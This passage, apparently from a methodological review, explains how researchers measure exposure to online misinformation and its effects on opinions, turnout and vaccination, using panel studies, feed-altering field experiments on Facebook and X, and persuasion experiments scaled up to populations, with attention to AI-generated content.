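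The same caution applies to a 2025 audit by Kapwing, a video-editing company, which opened a new YouTube account and judged that about a fifth of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. Most such videos are cheaply made entertainment, and established users may see a different mix. Neither the Indian figure nor the YouTube one is an estimate of how many people in a country saw AI-generated misinformation. Such an estimate would require a representative sample of people, a record of what appeared on their screens, and a check of whether each item was AI-generated and whether it was accurate.

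### People who never use AI

Surveys and company logs of AI use can't fill this gap, because people can encounter AI-generated content without using AI. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal and ambient exposure. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a vaccine. Ambient exposure comes from a person's surroundings, whether or not they choose to use AI, for example when an algorithm orders their news feed or a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first.

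A fake video sent to a family group chat is ambient exposure, since the person who receives it may never have opened an AI tool. In the American survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% cannot be treated as unexposed. Comparing vaccination among chatbot users and non-users could at best measure the effect of using a chatbot. The effect of synthetic posts would cancel out because they circulate in both groups.

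The two kinds of exposure therefore need different study designs. Researchers can follow individuals over time to study personal use. For ambient exposure, they usually have to compare whole populations, or one population before and after a change such as a new platform rule. Air pollution researchers can compare a dirty city with a clean one, but comparing places is harder with AI because a single software update can change what millions of people see wherever they live.

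### Researchers' access to data

For years, many researchers and journalists tracked posts on Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which public posts were attracting likes, comments and shares. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better for measuring exposure in one respect, because it includes view counts. But only approved academic and non-profit researchers can use it, which excludes most newsrooms. View counts also don't show who saw a post.

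Collaborating with a company can give researchers much deeper access, but on the company's terms. In the 2020 election project, the academics asked Meta for more detail about its emergency moderation measures and did not get it. They also had no record of which users had spread a given post, a restriction meant to protect users' privacy. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

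The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Under one of the two routes in Article 40, platforms must provide data that is already public to qualifying researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections and public health. Enforcement has been slow, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

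The other route, open since October 29, 2025, covers non-public data, which could include how many people in each age group or region saw a set of posts. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, that country is Ireland. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and show that the data is necessary and will be secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

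The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The first ground could matter a great deal for AI-generated content, because a platform that never checked its posts for watermarks would have records of who saw each post but not of whether it was made with AI.

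## Panel studies that follow the same people

Exposure records show who encountered a piece of content, but not how it affected them. In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions at two or more times, record what the participants saw in between, and test whether those who saw more of the content changed their answers more.

Suppose researchers ask the same people in April and again in October to rate a candidate from 0 to 100. Among people who saw fake posts praising the candidate between the two surveys, the average rating goes from 60 to 63. Among people who saw none, it goes from 40 to 41. The October survey alone would show a gap of 22 points, but 20 of those points were already there in April. The exposed group rose by three points and the other group by one, so the panel estimate of the effect is two points.

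### What a panel removes and what it leaves

A common model for panel data is

Y_it = a_i + g_t + bX_it + e_it

Here Y_it is person *i*'s answer at time *t*, a_i is everything about that person that stays constant, g_t is anything that shifts everyone equally, X_it is exposure, b is its effect, and e_it is whatever remains. Subtracting the first wave from the second gives

ΔY_i = Δg + bΔX_i + Δe_i

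The constant a_i has dropped out, so researchers don't need to measure a person's upbringing or lifelong party loyalty, as long as its influence on the answers stays the same. Statisticians call this a fixed-effects model.

Subtraction assumes that the April gap would have persisted in full without the posts. But people who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more moderate one the next time. Researchers can instead control for the earlier answer and estimate from the data how much of the gap would have persisted. If the 20-point gap would have shrunk to 18 on its own, the posts account for four points rather than two.

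Neither method accounts for causes that change between waves. Someone who is warming to a candidate for other reasons may start following the candidate's supporters and so see more fake posts. Researchers would then attribute to the posts a change that was already under way. This is a serious problem for studies of misinformation because, as Budak and colleagues found in their review, exposure is concentrated among people with strong motives to seek it out.

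Events can also change exposure and opinion at the same time. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which every 25,000 additional retweets of Russian propaganda accounts in 2016 predicted a rise of about one percent in Donald Trump's polls. The retweets may have caused the rise, or campaign news may have influenced both. A panel can compare people over the same weeks, but a debate that pleases one candidate's supporters and annoys everyone else will still distort the comparison.

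The term g_t can hide real effects too. If television news repeats a false claim until nearly everyone has heard it, the claim may shift the exposed and unexposed groups equally, and g_t will include that shift as part of the general trend.

### The Russian campaign on Twitter

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves from April to late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and identified the ones from the Russian accounts, which measures only potential exposure because the users may not have seen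 every post.

The survey asked people where they, Trump and Hillary Clinton stood on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and on political ideology. The 18 outcomes were nine changes in people's own positions and nine changes in how far apart they thought the candidates were. The estimated relationships with exposure averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for positions and 0.06 for the perceived distance between candidates. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

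The researchers also tested how large an effect their data could exclude, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is zero. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations, which is six points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. This is a loose limit by the standards of political advertising. A field experiment that the study cites found that targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

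For voting, the researchers compared each person's April preference between Trump and Clinton with their November vote. They estimated that the Russian posts moved a net 0.18% of users away from Trump. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.15% away from Trump to 0.78% towards him. A 95% interval, which most of the other studies here use, would run from about 1.3% away to 1.0% towards.

Eady and colleagues compare the upper limit with Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 percentage points). But the limit applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, and each switch from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78% shift among them would move the overall margin by about 0.33 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21). If that movement were the same in every state, it would exceed Trump's margin in Michigan (0.23 points)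 but not in Pennsylvania (0.72) or Wisconsin. The study therefore makes it unlikely that these Twitter posts decided the election by changing the minds of the people who received them.

The study is much weaker evidence about what the posts could have done to a different audience. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, and a small group of heavily exposed users largely determines the estimates. Most of these people could not have moved much further towards Trump. The long gap between survey waves also means the study could have missed a change of opinion that had faded by autumn, although such a change would not have affected the vote.

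### Visitors to untrustworthy websites

*"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (Guess, Lockett and colleagues, 2020) uses three American panels from 2018, each surveyed twice. The summer panel began with 1,718 people, the autumn panel with 3,378 and the winter panel with 4,907. Tracking software recorded the websites that some participants visited in the one to three weeks before the first survey. The researchers counted a person as exposed after one visit to any site on a list of untrustworthy publishers.

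The table shows how visitors and non-visitors differed in autumn, after controls for party, ideology, feelings about Trump, political knowledge, age, race and education. The estimates come from the study's *Online Appendix B* (2020), and the intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference for visitors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the news media (0–100) | −10.5 | −15.1 to −5.9 |
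| Preference for own party over the other (gap between two 0–100 ratings) | 9.2 | 3.3 to 15.2 |
| Republicans' belief in a false pro-Republican claim (1–4) | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| Republicans' belief in a false pro-Democratic claim (1–4) | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.03 |
| Certain to vote, or already voted (percentage points) | −4 | −14 to 6 |
| Willingness to take other political action (1–5) | 0.62 | 0.21 to 1.03 |

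The interval for voting rules out a fall of more than 14 points or a rise of more than six. A shift of one point can decide an election, so this result can't show whether the sites affect election results. The intervals for belief exclude zero, but that shows only an association.

The data come from panels, but the researchers did not analyze change over time. They measured browsing before the first wave and did not control for earlier answers to the same questions. People who already distrusted the media may simply have been more likely to visit these sites.

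An experiment in the same autumn panel suggests that this happened. In the second wave, the researchers randomly assigned people to read a false pro-Republican article, a false pro-Democratic article or a piece about cooking. The false articles raised belief in their central claims. Among Republicans, for example, a story about George Soros and a migrant caravan raised belief by 0.18 on the four-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.32). But neither article changed feelings towards the media, and the intervals exclude a fall of more than about two points. Website visitors were more than ten points colder towards the media. Either distrust leads people to the sites, or repeated reading has an effect that a single article doesn't.

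The experiment also found that reading either false article raised the share of people certain to vote by about 20 percentage points. This result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it, because such a large effect from one article is implausible and the autumn analysis has 3,265 cases although only 2,948 people took part in that wave.

### Turnout records instead of survey answers

Official voter files avoid the problem of people misreporting whether they voted. *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) used them to study Georgia's Senate runoff elections of January 2021, which followed weeks of false claims by Trump and his allies that the presidential election had been stolen. The researchers matched about 40,000 Twitter users to their voting records, then identified those who had liked or retweeted posts promoting or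 rejecting the claims. The records also showed whether each person had voted in earlier elections, which served the same purpose as an earlier survey answer.

People who had promoted the fraud claims were less likely to vote than their past turnout and other characteristics predicted, while people who had shared or liked posts against the claims were more likely to vote. Both associations were small but distinguishable from zero.

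Green and colleagues do not present either association as a causal effect. Liking a post is a choice that usually reflects a settled view, so the study measures engagement rather than exposure. The study also had no real unexposed group, since almost everyone in the country had heard the claims. The people who endorsed them may have been especially devoted to Trump and less inclined to vote in an election without him on the ballot. Controlling for turnout in past midterms reduces this last problem but may not remove it.

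Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025), in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?*, examined precinct results from the same runoff using five measures of Trump's popularity. PsyPost's *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* reports a modest fall in turnout among Trump supporters that had disappeared by subsequent elections. If those later elections included the 2022 midterms, when Trump was not a candidate, his absence from the ballot is a less convincing explanation for the fall in 2021.

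Kim and colleagues found a larger association in the 2016 election. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the vote. The researchers looked for advertisements from undisclosed sponsors that could discourage voting, including calls for a boycott, false voting instructions and promotions of third-party candidates. Some, such as an accurate advertisement for a minor party, would not count as misinformation.

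After weighting the unexposed group to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including past turnout, the researchers estimated that 65.9% of exposed people voted, compared with 67.8% of unexposed people. The 95% interval for the difference of 1.86 percentage points is roughly 0.5 to 3.2, which excludes both zero and a fall of four points. But the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political advertisements, or only with those who had seen none.

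The researchers argue that there is no self-selection because people don't choose the advertisements they see. But advertisers can still select who sees them. These advertisements went disproportionately to non-white voters in minority counties of battleground states, and a sponsor could have picked people who were already unlikely to vote. A check against 2012 turnout showed little sign of this, though it can't rule out reasons for not voting that were new in 2016.

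The study also converts its estimate to about 4.7 million lost votes nationally. That is roughly 1.9% of all American adults, so the figure would be right only if every adult had seen one of the advertisements. If a third had, the same effect would mean about 1.5 million lost votes.

### How noise in the exposure measure shrinks the estimate

Kim and colleagues criticise the earlier Twitter research for inferring exposure from the accounts people followed. Random error in an exposure measure pulls the estimated effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. In the simplest case,

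estimated slope = true slope × reliability

reliability = variance of true exposure / (variance of true exposure + variance of error)

Suppose each additional fake post a day raises a candidate's rating by two points, true exposure has a variance of 9 across people, and measurement error adds a variance of 3. The reliability of measured exposure is 9/12, or 0.75, so the estimated effect will average 1.5 points.

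Measurement error can shrink the estimated effect much more when a study compares changes in exposure between two periods. Most people's exposure is fairly stable, and subtraction removes the stable part but keeps the errors from both periods. Suppose true exposure has a variance of 9 in each period, measurement error has a variance of 3, and true exposure in the two periods has a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the true change is then 2 × 9 × (1 − 0.8) = 3.6, and the variance of the error is 2 × 3 = 6. Reliability falls to 3.6/9.6, or 0.375, so a true effect of 2 points would be estimated as 0.75. A confidence interval that appears to exclude effects above one point would, after correction for measurement error, exclude only those above about 2.7.

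The Twitter study avoided this extra loss by counting all posts since April instead of subtracting one period from another. But its count was a less reliable measure of what people saw because some read most of their feed and others almost none. If everyone had read the same share, the measure would have been quite reliable, since people with higher counts would still have seen more. If the reliability was 0.5, the limit on changes in opinion rises from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

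The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to true exposure and to the outcome. Self-reports probably break that assumption. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two American panels, one from the 2020 election with tracking data for 624 people and one from the pandemic with tracking data for 1,010. They measured how well people could tell true stories from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the election panel, people who reported more YouTube use scored slightly higher, with a coefficient of 0.011 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.017), but tracked YouTube use was not significantly related to the score.

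If self-reports were just a noisier version of the tracking data, they should have shown the weaker relationship. Li and colleagues suspect that known biases in how people report their social media use explain this, although the tracking may also have missed some devices. Their results concern time spent on a platform, which is a poor measure of how much false content someone saw there.

### Applying the design to AI-generated content

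All these panels ended by June 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. Researchers can use the same design to study chatbots, with conversation logs as the exposure measure. A fixed-effects model would control for lasting differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't, but not for the reasons someone starts asking about a subject. A new worry about a vaccine may lead a parent to consult a chatbot, so chatbot use and doubt would rise together even if the answers were accurate and reassuring. Frequent survey waves would help show whether the doubt came first.

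To measure exposure to synthetic posts, researchers would need to classify what people saw in every wave, and detector errors may change between waves. If a detector catches 90% of synthetic images in April but only 60% of those from a newer generator in October, recorded exposure can fall while true exposure rises. Researchers can reduce this problem by storing the posts and running the same up-to-date detector on both waves.

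A panel must also be very large to measure the effect of content that few people saw. Suppose that 2% of a 1,500-person panel saw a particular fake video, and that changes in people's ratings of a candidate have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the video's effect would extend about seven points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to one point either side would take nearly 80,000 people.

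## Field experiments that change what people see

Panel studies can't fully separate the effect of content from the reasons people saw it. In a field experiment, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen people, while everyone keeps using the platform in daily life. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in party loyalty, distrust of vaccines and everything else that might affect the outcome, including things nobody measured. If the groups' survey answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the change in feeds caused the difference.

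Some participants don't stick to their assignment. Dropping them would spoil the comparison, because people who comply may differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, and can then scale up the result:

effect of the change = difference in outcome between groups / difference in actual use

If a payment for leaving Facebook cuts use by 83% and lowers a score by 0.10 standard deviations, the estimated effect of leaving is a drop of 0.10/0.83, or about 0.12 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the payment affects the score only by changing how much people use Facebook.

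### What the researchers take away

How much an experiment reveals about misinformation depends on what it changes. Deactivating an account removes false posts, but it also removes accurate news, political advertisements and friends' pictures, and it frees time for other activities. Changing the ranking keeps people on the platform but replaces some of the posts they see. Removing one kind of post, such as reshares, is a narrower change, but it still removes both true and false posts.

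None of the experiments described here removed content because it was AI-generated. To do that, researchers would have to classify every item as it loaded, and detector errors would cause them to remove some human-made posts and leave some AI-generated ones. They would also have to decide what to show in place of the removed posts. The experiment would estimate the effect of using AI to make a claim if the replacement were a human-made version of the same claim, and the effect of the content itself if the replacement were an unrelated post.

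### The 2020 experiments with Meta

The academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 American election ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). According to Iyer, these users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

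A companion experiment tested the effect of reshares, which help posts go viral. For three months, a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization and belief in various factual claims did not detectably change, although there was some sign that they knew less about recent news.

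*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether online echo chambers drive people apart. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, the study moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of about half of 23,377 Facebook users. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of the eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including belief in false claims and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

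However, this was a weak test of misinformation. Sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation supplied about 2.0 posts a day in the control group's feeds and 1.4 in the treated group's. Over three months, a treated user's feed had only about 56 fewer of these posts, in a feed of more than 250 posts a day.

The most drastic intervention was to take people off the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the rest, the control group, $25 to deactivate for one week. Because the control group also took a break, the two groups' experiences were more alike, and the estimates cover only the remaining five weeks.

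Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations. It may also have improved their ability to tell true statements from misinformation by 0.042 standard deviations, though this effect was not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. An index that included both kinds of knowledge fell by 0.033, which was not distinguishable from zero. A null result for a whole platform can therefore come from two effects that partly cancel. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also finds that people who leave Facebook know less about the news.

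The estimates for polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. For turnout, the intervals exclude changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.090 on Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump. On a scale where a vote for Trump counts as 1 and a vote for Biden as −1, the average fell by 0.026 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.046). Allcott and colleagues don't treat this result as established because it narrowly missed the threshold they set in advance to allow for multiple tests. A real effect of this size would shift the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points among people like the participants, which is a lot in a close election. But it would be the effect of everything on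 Facebook, including campaign advertising and arguments with friends, and nobody could say how much came from misinformation.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook study, and about 0.2% of them ended up in the sample. Everyone in the sample was willing to give up the platform for the money on offer, so the people most attached to it are probably missing.

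Allcott's team also ran an experiment on political advertisements on the two platforms. A Cato Institute brief describes the ads' impact on the 2020 election as minimal at most, with an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. If returns stayed constant, a million dollars could have gained up to 30,000 net votes, so the experiment doesn't exclude an effect that would matter in a close state.

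### The dispute over the comparison feed

Around the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argue that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. If so, the gap between those feeds and the chronological ones partly reflects the emergency measures, and it is a poor guide to whether the algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy sources.

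The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It narrows the meaning of the null results for attitudes without showing that they are wrong, since the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrictive algorithm. The reshare and like-minded experiments ran over the same months, so the same caution applies to them. If the algorithm had already removed much of the most inflammatory material from everyone's feed, these treatments had less left to remove. Without full details of the measures, the academics could not easily have corrected for this.

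### Experiments on X that did find changes

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, worked without a platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans completed a ten-day study with a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. The experiment worked as follows:

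1. The extension sent each batch of posts to a server before the participant saw it.
2. A language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence.
3. The system marked any post that contained at least four of the eight.
4. After three days without changes, it moved the marked posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another, for seven days. Each group had its own control group.

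Moving the hostile posts down reduced people's exposure to them by 91% and raised warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Inserting more hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.5 points (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small, though their being in opposite directions, as expected, makes it more likely that they are real. The final survey came the day after the study ended, so it can't show how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness changed only in the short surveys that appeared within the feed.

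The other experiment used X's own algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter used the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

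| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

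The asymmetry may come from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users who were new to it began following those activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so someone who switches the algorithm off keeps seeing the activists' posts. Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out, is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after they reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but the groups could still differ in personality.

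### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think this mechanism could also explain Meta's null results. Most people in the Meta experiments had used the platforms for years, and by 2020 the algorithm might already have shaped whom they followed and what they believed. An experiment that removes content at that stage estimates the effect of taking it away from people who have already seen a lot of it, which may differ from the effect of its never having appeared. If the first few exposures have most of the effect, removing the content later may change nothing.

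The treatments also differed in how directly they targeted hostile content. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by the political leaning of their source, which lowered the share of uvcivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content and removed most of the hostile ones from view. Their participants on X also saw more political content. About 32% of the posts they saw at the start concerned politics or social issues, partly because the researchers had screened out people with almost no such posts. On Facebook in 2020, political content made up 6.9% of what the typical user saw.

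Even so, the results differ less than the headlines suggest. Gauthier's estimates for political opinions range from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about that size or larger on Facebook. In *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, Dolan (2026) reports that Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, calls effects of this size small by the usual statistical conventions. The two X experiments also had different results for affective polarization, which changed when researchers singled out hostile posts but not when X's algorithm was switched on.

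The evidence from X on misinformation is indirect because neither team separated false posts from true ones or AI-generated posts from human-made ones. But the browser extension shows that researchers can filter content by type without a platform's permission, and in principle they could replace the hostility score with an AI detector. The method works only in desktop browsers, and Piccardi's version judged posts by their text, so it would have missed a fake video with a harmless caption.

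### Warning readers about AI images

One field experiment does concern generative AI, though it tested a warning and did not expose anyone to false news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers were randomly assigned one of two short picture quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which had been made with AI. The other showed real pictures and asked which countries they were taken in.

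People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Their concern about misinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the other group. Their trust in news outlets and social platforms, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations according to the 2025 paper, or 0.05 according to slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026.

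The researchers also tracked about 6,000 of these readers afterwards. Those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. The effect then shrank and was no longer statistically significant for days six to ten alone. After five months, the share still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group, because about a third fewer had cancelled.

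People can trust a news source less and still use it more if their trust in the alternatives falls further. A reader who has just failed to spot fake pictures may trust every source a little less but see more value in a newspaper that checks its pictures. Campante and colleagues formalize this in a model where misinformation makes all sources less reliable but harms trustworthy ones less, so demand for trustworthy sources can rise.

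The AI quiz was also much harder than the country quiz, and failing a quiz on any subject might change behavior. The researchers checked for this among people who took the country quiz and found no difference between those who thought it was hard and those who didn't. This is only partly reassuring, because perceived difficulty was not randomly assigned. The change in concern may also have been brief. In a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026, concern was almost the same in both groups, with a margin of error (about 0.11 standard deviations) small enough to rule out a difference as large as the original one.

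Almost all participants subscribed to a respected newspaper, so the results may not apply to people who get their news from TikTok or distrust newspapers. The same team registered a larger trial on deepfake videos for autumn 2025, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 subscribers. One of its three groups receives no email, which will help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of hearing from the newspaper.

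### Effects that pass through other people

Nearly all these experiments randomize individuals, so they measure what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. If a false post were removed from the whole platform, friends would stop repeating it, journalists would have nothing to report, and politicians would not respond to it. These spillovers between people can make the effect on a society much larger than the effect measured on individuals.

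Suppose a false post about a vaccine circulates in a town. The table shows the percentage of people who refuse the vaccine, depending on whether they saw the post and whether their neighbours did.

| | Neighbours did not see it | Neighbours saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Person did not see it | 2% | 4% |
| Person saw it | 3% | 5% |

If researchers hide a post from a few randomly chosen people while the rest of the town sees it, and the rate is 5% among those who saw it and 4% among those who didn't, they estimate an effect of one percentage point. But if the rate would have been 2% without the post, the full effect is three points. The experiment misses two of them because the control group heard the claim from neighbours. The comparison may instead overstate the harm if people who see a crude fake warn their friends about it.

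Facebook's experiment during the 2010 American congressional election suggests that indirect effects can be much larger than direct ones. The company randomly varied which of 61 million users saw messages encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages increased turnout by about 60,000 votes directly and by another 280,000 through friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have captured less than a fifth of the total. The researchers detected the indirect effect by comparing friends of people who received the message with friends of people who didn't. The influence passed only between close friends, and a reminder to vote may spread differently from a false claim.

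The Meta studies have the same weakness. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own reading the algorithm had shaped. Allcott and colleagues caution that removing Facebook for many people at once could change how they get information and what the media cover, effects their experiment could not measure.

A partial solution is to randomize whole groups. Researchers could hide a category of posts from everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare vaccination rates. The comparison would include effects that spread through conversations between neighbours, coverage in local newspapers and the reactions of local politicians. Researchers could also vary the proportion of people shielded, for example by hiding the posts from only half the people in a third group of towns. They could then compare the people in those towns who could still see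 the posts with people in towns where nothing was hidden, to estimate how much of the effect came through other people.

Assigning whole towns rather than individuals reduces statistical power. People in one town share the same clinics and local news, so adding towns helps far more than adding people in each. Friendships also cross town boundaries, which makes the groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. Assigning clusters of users who mostly interact with each other would reduce this leakage, but such clusters may not match the districts that report votes or vaccinations.

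National television and national politicians reach every town, so even this design misses effects that pass through them. If a fake recording leads a party to replace its candidate, voters in every group face the new candidate, and the difference between the groups may be zero. Measuring such an effect would require comparing whole countries or using an outside event, such as a platform outage, that changes exposure for an entire population.

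## Persuasion experiments and how they are scaled up to populations

A persuasion experiment can test the effect of a single recording or rumour, which field experiments seldom show because they change a whole feed or a broad category of posts. Researchers show the item to randomly chosen people in an online survey, show other people something unrelated, and compare the two groups' answers. They then multiply the difference by the number of people who saw the item in real life. They can do all this after the event if they have a copy of the item and a count of its audience.

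For a set of items, the calculation is

change per person = Σ (viewsᵢ × effectᵢ) / N

where viewsᵢ is the number of times people saw item *i*, effectᵢ is the average change that one view causes, and N is the size of the population. Suppose that in a country of ten million, one false post lowers willingness to vaccinate by 2 percentage points per view and gets 100,000 views, while another lowers it by only 0.5 points but gets two million views. The first post lowers the national average by 0.02 points and the second by 0.1, so the weaker post does five times as much damage.

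### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best-known use of this method is a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. It covers links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook from January to March 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describe the steps:

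1. The researchers showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked. They asked about willingness to take a vaccine before and after. A single false item lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on average.
2. They repeated the experiment with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared vaccine articles.
3. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. Only one quality consistently predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms health. False headlines did more damage on average, but falsity stopped predicting the effect once the researchers accounted for suggested harm.
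4. From such ratings and language-processing software, they predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times.
5. They multiplied each predicted effect by Facebook's count of views and added up the results.

The prediction step was needed because no survey could test 13,206 headlines. The second experiment had only about 110 participants per headline, too few to measure a shift of a point or two for any one headline. The totals therefore depend heavily on the statistical link between how much harm a headline suggests and how large an effect it has.

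Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of 0.056 points (8.7 million views at 1.5 points each, divided by 233 million users). Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

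Most of the difference came from reach. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, got 54.9 million views. It would have done as much harm as all the flagged links together if it lowered vaccination intentions by only about 0.24 points per view. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that this is the usual pattern, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

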